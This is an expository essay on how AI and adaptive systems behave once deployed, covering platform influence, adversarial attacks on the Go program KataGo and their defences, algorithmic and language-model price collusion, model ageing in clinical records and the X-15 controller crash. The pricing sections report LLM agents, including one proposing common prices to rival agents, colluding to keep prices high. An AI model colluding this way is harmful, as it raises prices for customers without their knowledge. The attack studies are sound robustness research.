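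Nobody can test every action a platform could take, but any single experiment gives a lower bound on its power to change users' behavior. The sleep campaign shows that the platform could change late-night use by at least 14.75% of its usual level, on average, by promoting one set of clips. Estimating this power doesn't require knowing how the algorithm works or what the firm wants, which makes the measure attractive to competition authorities.

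The result depends on whose behaviour is measured. A platform may have little power over what viewers watch but a great deal over what creators make, for example if its slight preference for longer videos leads thousands of creators to lengthen theirs. Hardt and colleagues show in a simple model that the ability to personalise decisions increases a monopoly's power, while competition reduces it and can leave two firms that offer perfect substitutes with none. A firm with less power can gain less by steering people instead of fitting its model to existing data.

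Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of power for online search in *An Engine Not a Camera*. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their clicks and randomly rearranged their search results, imitating a change to the search engine's ranking. The top result lost a large share of its clicks when it was moved down. Ordinary click records can't isolate this effect, since pages near the top may get more clicks because they are better. The experiment measured people's immediate response. If a search engine permanently put worse results first, some users might learn to scroll further or switch to a competitor.

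### From a trial to full use

An effect found in a small trial may change or disappear when everyone uses the system. If a routing app sends a random 1% of drivers from a crowded road to a quiet one, they save time. If it then sends everyone to the quiet road, that road fills up, as it did for the van firm. The trial correctly measured the benefit for a few drivers, but they benefited only because the others stayed on the crowded road.

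The sleep experiment has a related problem because its recommender learns from all users together. Responses in the boosted group may therefore have changed what the control group saw. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make their estimate too low, because both groups would have shifted in the same direction. They expect the problem to be small, since only a tenth of users received the boost. In a full launch, the recommender would have about ten times as many of these responses to learn from, and we cannot tell from the trial how that would change its recommendations.

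Short trials also give people little time to learn. The researchers in Kenya tried to compensate by holding focus groups on how best to change each behaviour and discussing such methods with participants when they joined. But participants usually faced a new challenge each week and earned only about $4 from it. A real lender might use one formula for years, which would give someone time to write and sell software that fakes phone calls.

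Such software would make the estimated costs outdated. If it made gaming ten times cheaper in the example with one input, the robust rule's average squared error would rise from 0.29 to about 22, far worse than ignoring the input. The rule is robust only to the amount of gaming its designers expected, so a lender would have to keep measuring the costs for as long as it used the rule.

Other responses may take longer than a trial lasts and affect both groups equally. If celebrity clips become more popular, creators will make more of them, and users in the control group will see them too. Comparing the two groups would not reveal that change, however long the experiment ran. A platform could measure more of this effect by randomly assigning whole cities instead of individuals, at least where creators mainly serve a local audience. But there are far fewer cities than people, so chance differences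 between the groups would be larger, and the platform would have to keep some cities on the old system for months or years.

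## Studies of adapting opponents and interacting AI systems

A rival that profits from the mistakes of a delivery firm's routing agent will look for the conditions the agent handles worst and try to bring them about. If the agent copes badly with closed roads, the rival has a reason to get roads closed, whereas a water main that could burst and close a road is no more likely to do so. An AI system's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent that learns.

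Suppose a program mishandles one situation in 10,000. If situations arise at random, a test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of missing the fault. But an opponent that finds this situation and can steer the program into it wins every time. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared blocking some of a game-playing program's moves at random with letting an adversary learn which ones to block. The adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random blocking in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531 states.

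A strategy's exploitability is the amount that a perfect opponent could gain against it. Suppose a program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, a net gain of 0.25 per game. Against opponents that always play scissors, the program gains 0.25 per game, while a program that chooses evenly at random breaks even. A test against scissors players would therefore rank the exploitable program above the random one, which no opponent can exploit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs in this way.

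### The attack on KataGo

Go is a good game for studying this problem because the rules never change, programs play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The programs also learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent throughout training. Idealised forms of such self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this protection holds in practice by training an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could not see KataGo's parameters, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's replies.

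The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass early, and trained another adversary.

One adversarial program beat the Go program KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It won all 1,048 games against a patched version of KataGo that played without search. It still won 95.7% of games when the patched version searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version searching ten million positions per move, it won 72%. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human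 experts learned to win with the same strategy, which also worked against other Go programs.

Yet amateurs can beat this adversary. It had found a hole in KataGo's play without becoming good at Go.

### Defences against fresh attackers

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. In the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

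| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gives up a group, then revives it | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
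| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But it won 81% of games at the lower search setting, where the defender was still fairly strong, after using less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

Defending against a fixed attack took little effort. The final defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against. But it did not apply what it had learned to slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that always faces its equal gains little from exploring odd positions.

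A defence can also look better than it is because the attacker failed to find a good strategy. The defenders from rounds five, six and eight did well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the ninth attacker beat all three. The earlier attackers had apparently got stuck on poor strategies.

### What later experiments found

Tseng and colleagues hoped that training against a varied pool of opponents would work better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several such methods in a different two-player game. Most of the resulting programs were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a freshly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

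*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The exploiters gained about one point per round against an early version but found later versions increasingly hard to exploit. This suggests that self-play can remove a program's weaknesses in a small game, though a stronger exploiter might have found others.

Systems outside games, like KataGo, can remain vulnerable to new attackers after being retrained to resist earlier ones. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Retraining the network cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. Language model defences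 tested only on known attacks have also often failed against attackers who adapt.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, also beat KataGo without a trick, winning a match 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and Shin began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. That game was a quiet contest over territory, so it is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength, not about whether the ring attack still works.

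### Pricing programs that learn from each other

In Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, but two shops that set prices by algorithm can both gain at their customers' expense. Suppose each earns £10 a day if both charge a high price and £6 if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns £14 that day. If the rival never reacts, undercutting pays. If the rival responds with two days of low prices, the shop that undercut earns £14 + £6 + £6 = £26 over three days, instead of the £30 it would have earned if both had kept prices high. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, as long as each shop expects the other to retaliate.

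Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, examined whether simple algorithms using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, would learn to collude by themselves. In the basic version, two identical sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time and could base each price on recent ones. The sellers had no knowledge of the market and no way to communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, each until behaviour stabilised.

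The theory of Q-learning does not guarantee that the algorithms will converge, because each seller's environment keeps changing as the other seller learns. In practice, they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old price. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

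The punishment matters as evidence because high prices alone may only mean that the algorithms learned badly. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which sellers that had no memory, and so could not punish anyone, restricted output even more than sellers with memory.

The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 300,000 rounds would take 34 years. A firm could train the algorithm in a simulation first, but its rivals might not behave like the simulated ones. Critics also pointed out that competitors could easily exploit such algorithms, so firms might never adopt them.

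### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need the long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 rounds, equivalent to about ten months of daily prices. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round.

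The researchers did 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. One version repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were much higher with the first version, and profits were close to monopoly level. When asked, the agents given that version also knew that lower prices sell more. A firm could therefore raise its prices considerably by rewording a sentence that no regulator would find suspicious.

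To find out why, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from an early round and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than before. This is good evidence that aiming to avoid a price war helps keep prices up, since nothing else about the market had changed. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much later model that newer ones have since surpassed.

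Agents that can exchange messages may collude more openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by the testing company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents while running a simulated vending business.

### Do the simulations carry over to real markets?

Real sellers differ from one another more than the simulated ones do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 as sellers and varied one feature at a time. They made an agent patient or impatient by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

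| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An impatient seller prefers £14 today to £10 today, whatever happens tomorrow, so the threat of retaliation has little effect on it. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot tell when to retaliate. The difference in model size did not help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed high when firms used different pricing agents. Variety among sellers therefore protects customers only if it makes sellers less patient or less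 able to monitor each other or retaliate.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) analysed price records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

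An event such as new competition nearby could both change a station's margins and lead its manager to adopt the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's other stations that adopted as a sign that headquarters had driven the decision. Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but not at stations with no competitor in their postcode. If the software had only predicted demand better, those stations should have gained too.

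In areas with two petrol stations, margins did not change when only one adopted algorithmic pricing. When both did, margins rose by 38% and prices by four cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. The exact size of the rise in margins is uncertain, because an earlier draft by Assad and colleagues put it at 28%. Their published version also reports that in areas with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted algorithmic pricing.

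This fits the simulations well. The timing does too, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. But nobody outside the firms knows what the software was doing. It may have learned to retaliate, or managers may have spent the year learning which settings were most profitable. Germany also requires stations to report price changes in real time, so a rival's price cut is unusually easy to spot. The result could be quite different in a market with secret discounts.

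The case for taking algorithmic collusion seriously is fairly strong in markets where two or three sellers can see each other's prices, but weak in markets with many sellers or hidden prices.

### Markets where agents trade

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) had language-model agents both buy and sell, and changed the trading rules while keeping the models and payoffs the same. One such change was from a continuous auction to bargaining in pairs. Changing the rules altered the results about as much as large differences between model families did. An agent that trades sensibly in one kind of market may therefore do badly in another, even with the same goods and rivals.

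An experiment's rules can also hide effects that would matter elsewhere. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), 15 agents built on three small models traded one stock for 25 rounds. Each began with at most five shares and about 1,000 units of cash, and the market had standing orders to buy 300 shares at 99.5 and sell 300 at 100. The agents' combined starting cash could buy only about 150 shares, so they could hardly move the price. The experiment can show whether agents built on the same model tend to trade together, but not whether this would cause a crash in a thinner market.

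### Settling, cycling and escalation

Systems that adapt to each other can settle into stable behaviour, cycle, or escalate, and over a short period these can look alike. Two shops that undercut each other by a penny a day appear to be in an escalating price war, but they are in a cycle if one of them jumps back to a high price whenever margins vanish and the undercutting starts again. An observer needs to see more than one full round to tell the difference.

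Researchers can test whether behaviour has settled by disturbing it and seeing whether it returns. The Q-learning sellers passed this test when they went back to their old prices after a price cut. Settled behaviour can still be harmful, as it was for these sellers' customers, who went on paying too much.

The best test for cycling in a contest is to play every version against every earlier one. If strategies are cycling, old ones start to win again. In the nine rounds of Go training, both attackers and defenders generally beat all their earlier opponents, which suggests escalation rather than cycling. Cycling was possible in principle, because the ring attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the ring attacker. A developer who always replaced the current champion with a player that beat it could cycle through these three forever.

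Escalation shows up as a quantity that keeps growing, such as prices or the computing power spent on attack and defence. If one shop always charges 5% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1% less than the first shop, prices rise by about 4% each round and double every 18 rounds, even though each rule looks harmless on its own. A price ceiling would stop the rise, but only if it were set beforehand, because automated traders can move prices faster than people can step in, as they did in the flash crash of 2010.

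Many records are too short to tell these outcomes apart. Keppo and colleagues' five sellers had not settled on high prices by the end of the experiment, but they might have later. In Germany, most stations that adopted the software did so in mid-2017, and margins took about a year to rise, so records ending in December 2018 cover only about six months of higher margins.

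## Long-run records of systems in use

A model that works well at release may be much less accurate a few years later. Researchers can measure this decline with old records by training a model on data from one period and testing it, unchanged, on data from later periods. In most such studies nobody acted on the predictions, so they could not have changed the outcomes. Records of models in real use are harder to interpret, because a doctor who acts on a prediction may prevent the predicted event.

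### Measuring how a model ages

Many researchers instead split their data at random, so the training and test data both contain cases from every year, and the test cannot show whether a model gets worse as it ages. In an appendix to *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton reviewed all 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health. In 21 of them, the researchers ignored time when splitting their data, and the other two papers were unclear about it.

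Later data can also leak into a test less obviously, when researchers rescale the inputs. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, tested models that predict failures in data centres. Earlier researchers had rescaled the inputs using the whole dataset, including the period meant for testing. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used only the first period, because an operator would not have the later data yet. They concluded that drift had occurred if the model's error rate in the next period differed statistically significantly from its error rate in the training period. With 500,000 cases in each period, this method would count a rise from 5% to 5.1% as drift, though few operators would care about so small a change.

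For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a random patient who has the outcome a higher score than a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

A falling AUC does not prove that a model has aged, because the patients may simply have become harder to predict. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, therefore compare an old model with a new one on the same year's patients. They define the ageing effect after Δ years as the average, over all available years t, of

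(AUCₜ − AUCₜ₋Δ) / (AUCₜ − 0.5),

where AUCₜ belongs to a model trained on data from year t and AUCₜ₋Δ to a model trained Δ years earlier. Both are tested on year t. If the new model scores 0.80 and a four-year-old one scores 0.74, the old model has lost 0.06 of a possible 0.30, or 20%. If the new model also scores only 0.74, the ageing effect is zero and retraining would not help.

The formula somewhat overstates what a hospital could gain by retraining. Xiong and colleagues predict whether a patient will attempt suicide within a year, so a hospital would have to wait at least another year before it could train the "new" model.

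The ADAPT study used records of mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, from 2005 to 2021. The ADAPT method fits a separate model to each period and considers mixtures of these models that still predict current data reasonably well. It then chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across those mixtures.

| Method | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
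|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Maximin (guards against the worst case over all past periods) | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| One model trained on all past years | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM (draws on similar past years) | 6.5% | 18.0% |

A model trained only on the latest year lost more than 17% after eight years. Older data helped here, probably because it covered several sets of conditions and because suicide attempts are so rare that one year provides few examples.

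Maximin had the smallest loss in AUC after eight years, but it also started from a lower AUC. In its worst year, a newly trained Maximin model scored 0.721, compared with 0.833 for ADAPT. The ageing effect means little without the starting AUC, because a model that guessed at random would show no loss.

ADAPT also lost only 2.6% after two years when the researchers applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals. These results are good, but they come from old records. The method also assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require other measures.

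### Ageing in four industries

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, did an early study of how models age across industries. They used 32 datasets, covering delays at 15 US airports, the share prices of 11 companies, waits at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four standard types of model on each dataset, making 128 combinations. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on data from the year before a random date and tested it a random number of days later. They divided its mean squared error by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled.

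Performance degraded in 91% of the combinations, even though Vela and colleagues had excluded datasets with abrupt changes and models that predicted poorly from the start. Ageing was therefore common, but it is unclear how serious it usually was, because the paper gives no threshold for counting a model as degraded. Airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets. Some of the failures may also have simple causes. For instance, a random forest cannot predict a share price higher than any in its training data.

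Models degrade in different ways, and the differences matter to operators. In some models, errors grew gradually. In others, they jumped after a long period of good performance. One neural network predicted Basel's weather accurately for about a year and then deteriorated sharply. In still others, the typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad predictions widened, so a monitor that tracked only the median error would miss the problem.

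Some errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle. A model with this pattern might appear to have degraded badly six months after training, then recover by the end of the year. Training the weather network on three months of data instead of a full year made the swings larger.

Some models stayed accurate. A ridge regression, a simple linear model, did so for years on the same weather data on which the neural network failed. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. That goes a little too far, because in an environment that never changed, an unchanged model's average error would not depend on its age. The comparison does show that the same change can badly degrade one model and barely affect another. An operator choosing between two models should therefore compare how they perform a year or two after training as well as on the first day.

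### Clinical models over several years

The steepest decline in these clinical records had a mundane cause. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, studied models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used the records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. Two companies, Epic and Dascena, sell sepsis models but keep the details private, so the researchers built their own from the inputs that each company had published. They trained these models on patients from 2008–2010 and obtained the following AUCs:

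| Inputs and model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Dascena's inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

By the last period, the first network had lost nearly nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing. When the researchers split the same records at random, the same type of network scored 0.787.

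In October 2015 the hospital had switched to a new system of diagnosis codes, which the network had not been trained on. The version without the codes started only slightly lower than the version with them and ended about 0.15 higher. Dascena's inputs are mostly vital signs such as heart rate and temperature, which a change in billing codes does not affect. The performance of the network that used them fell only slightly.

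The remaining decline may partly reflect a change in how the hospital recorded sepsis. The study's definition dates the start of sepsis partly from when staff order laboratory samples. Over the years staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours, and the average recorded start moved from nine to 12 hours after admission, though patients may not have fallen ill any later.

Yang and colleagues stress that their results do not measure the companies' products, and that a hospital might have retrained its model. Epic's own model did badly in an outside test at a large academic hospital, where it had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026). The model may never have worked well there, so this result isn't evidence of ageing. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) pooled many studies and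 found an average AUC of 0.82 in training and 0.79 in validation. That gap isn't evidence of ageing either, because overfitting or differences between patients could explain it.

Other hospital records show slower declines. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes Young and Steele's study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland from 2016 to 2018. Four models that predicted deaths in hospital stayed useful for more than a year after training and then gradually got worse. Standard cross-validation, which reuses data from the training period, was a poor predictor of how long they would stay useful.

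Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, used records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on operations from 2017 to early 2019, along with EuroSCORE II, an established risk score. The performance of all six declined on at least three of five measures. Changes in record-keeping could again explain part of the decline. When a risk factor was missing, the researchers assumed the patient did not have it, so a hospital that became less careful about filling in forms would seem to have healthier patients.

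AUC can also miss serious errors in predicted risk. If every patient's true risk halves and the model's scores stay the same, the ranking is still correct and so is the AUC. But a patient with a score of 20% now has a 10% risk, and a hospital that treats everyone who scores above 15% will treat many people unnecessarily. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking of patients stayed stable but the predicted risks became less accurate. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* adds that models increasingly overpredicted risk as the events became rarer, and that every modelling method was affected.

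Researchers can mistake a language model's ordinary inconsistency for ageing. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The provider may have changed the model, but agents also give different results when nothing has changed. To separate these causes, the testers would have needed to ask each question several times on the same day.

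Several clinical models have continued to perform well on newer patients. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, used 75,247 hospital stays to test a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.89, and it did about as well on new patients as on old records. *External validation of the LENT and PROMISE prognostic scores* (2025) tested two scores that estimate survival in patients whose cancer has caused fluid to build up around the lungs. Both still performed well on patients diagnosed at a single hospital up to the end of 2023, although immunotherapy had changed lung cancer treatment by then. Researchers may be less likely to retest a score that doctors have already abandoned, so published records probably overstate how often scores stay accurate.

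### When a useful model looks wrong

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Their hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and treatment halves the risk, so the hospital records 20 heart attacks instead of 40. The model's predictions led to treatment that prevented 20 heart attacks, but comparing those predictions with the recorded outcomes makes the model appear to overstate risk by a factor of two.

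If the hospital retrains the model on these data without recording who received treatment, the new model predicts a risk of 20%. That is below the threshold, so the next 100 similar patients go untreated and 40 have heart attacks. The model trained after that predicts 40% again, and treatment resumes. The prediction keeps alternating between 20% and 40% with each retraining, and every second group has 20 heart attacks that treatment would have prevented.

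In *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They proposed including treatments in the model instead of simply refitting it.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated the effect with records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. The researchers trained a model to predict deaths, changed some recorded deaths to survivals as if doctors had acted on the predictions, and then retrained the model. Even when doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted, one round of retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors.

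Prevented deaths may not explain that whole decline. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called low-risk would be neglected and die. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. It would flag 90 of them, and doctors would save four or five. It would also correctly call about 400 patients low-risk, and four of them would die of neglect. Neglect therefore changes nearly as many records as treatment, and it adds deaths among the patients who look safest. A hospital where doctors never neglect low-risk patients might see a smaller decline.

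One model can also make another less accurate. In a second simulation, doctors used a model to prevent kidney injuries, which also prevented some deaths. A new model trained on the resulting records to predict deaths had 8% to 15% lower specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. When hospitals used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary of the published version. For example, if a doctor gives fluids because of a kidney warning, a prediction of death made an hour earlier is based on the patient's condition before the fluids changed it.

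### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Conversely, a model can harm patients while appearing to improve. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that has offered radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To spare patients pointless side effects, it starts using a model to select for treatment only those predicted to live at least six months. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

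Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. Without it, only 20 of the second group survive that long. After the hospital adopts the model and stops giving the second group radiotherapy, 20 more people die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

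The reverse happens with the heart patients, where the model is useful but its AUC falls. If the hospital also has 100 patients with a 10% risk, whom it never treats, the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 once the hospital starts treating the high-risk group, because that group then does nearly as well as the low-risk group. A hospital that judged the two models by AUC would therefore keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one.

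Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. This depends on whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and whether it now treats the patients with the best or worst outlook. Their rules assume that there are only two types of patient, that the earlier policy was the same for both, and that the mix of patients hasn't changed, so few hospitals could apply them directly.

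They also prove that if a model's predicted risks match outcomes both before and after doctors start to use it, using the model has not changed patients' outcomes. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom treatment had no effect. For example, if the model gave heart patients a 40% risk of a heart attack and 40% still had one after treatment, its predictions would look perfect even though the treatment had not helped.

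### Recording treatments and keeping a comparison group

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record when and how predictions influence care. They tested two ways to use such records when retraining a model, either adding an input that marks patients whose doctors acted on a prediction or leaving those patients out. Both helped, but neither fully restored performance.

In the heart example, neither would help. The hospital treated all 100 high-risk patients, so its new records include no high-risk patients who went untreated. A lender that always gives the same score to the same kind of applicant has the same problem, and some randomness solves it in both cases. If doctors do not see the predictions for a random half of the patients, and so do not prescribe them the treatment, the hospital can observe a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. It can then train a model that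 predicts both figures.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others do not. The trial randomises caregivers instead of patients because a doctor who sees warnings about some patients may start to treat similar patients differently too. The trial compares patients' outcomes, so it would expose the harm in the radiotherapy example even though the AUC had improved.

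The ethical objection is that patients in the comparison group may suffer harm that a prediction would have prevented. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in heart attack risk from 40% to 20%, a simple trial needs about 80 patients in each group. If doctors would not otherwise have treated the comparison group, about 16 of those 80 will have a preventable heart attack. Detecting a smaller fall, from 40% to 36%, takes about 2,300 patients per group, and on the same assumption about 92 people will have a preventable heart attack. Randomising by caregiver usually requires even more patients.

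This objection has good replies when a model is first launched. Nobody yet knows whether the model helps, and it could do harm, as the radiotherapy model would have done to the patients of every doctor who had access to it. Doctors without the model can still give any treatment they think right. If a hospital can train staff on only a few wards at a time, it can choose the order of the wards at random, so that no ward waits longer because of the trial.

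These replies become much weaker once a trial has found a clear benefit, because the hospital would then be knowingly leaving some patients worse off if it kept a permanent comparison group. It can still randomise where it is unsure, for example between two treatments or between thresholds of 25% and 30%. But this will not measure the untreated risk of patients far above the threshold. For them, the hospital should keep using the estimate from the original trial rather than replace it with one from a model retrained on treated patients.

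## Incidents in which a system acted on conditions that no longer held

Long-run records can show that a model got worse over several years, but they seldom show what went wrong on a particular day. After an accident, investigators can sometimes reconstruct events to the second, including what the system was responding to and which warnings people missed. But nobody reports on the days when the same system handled similar conditions without failing, so accident reports can't show how common such failures are. Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning that was one of many at the time can look obvious afterwards.

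### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. The third of the three aircraft, the only one with an adaptive flight controller, crashed in 1967, long before Rohrs and colleagues published their warnings about adaptive control. The controller adjusted a few settings by a fixed rule and learned nothing from data, so it was not AI, but it was meant to keep the plane's behaviour steady while conditions changed enormously.

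How far a plane's tail surfaces should move to correct an unwanted motion depends on the air. A movement that has little effect in the thin air at high altitude can move the plane violently lower down. The X-15's adaptive controller set the strength of its corrections, called the gain, without measuring the air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the tail surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the plane was on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation small. If the tail became ten times as effective during a descent, the controller had to cut the gain to a tenth.

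This worked well on most flights, and pilots found the plane easier to handle during re-entry than the two planes with conventional controllers. But the method relied on an excessive gain always producing an oscillation that the controller could detect. Slack in the control linkages could hide the oscillation for a while. Large, fast commands could also saturate the electronics and mask it, and the gain then rose when it should have fallen. On two flights, the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

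On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams took the plane up for its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the timeline. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a scientific experiment disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on and some of the controls cut out. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin about half a minute later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The plane started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

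*Breaking the Mishap Chain*, a book on aerospace accidents, attributes the controller's failure to reduce its gain to electrical disturbances. But in Barshi and colleagues' timeline, the disturbance ended 44 seconds before the oscillation began. NASA's 1971 explanation, saturation, fits that timing better.

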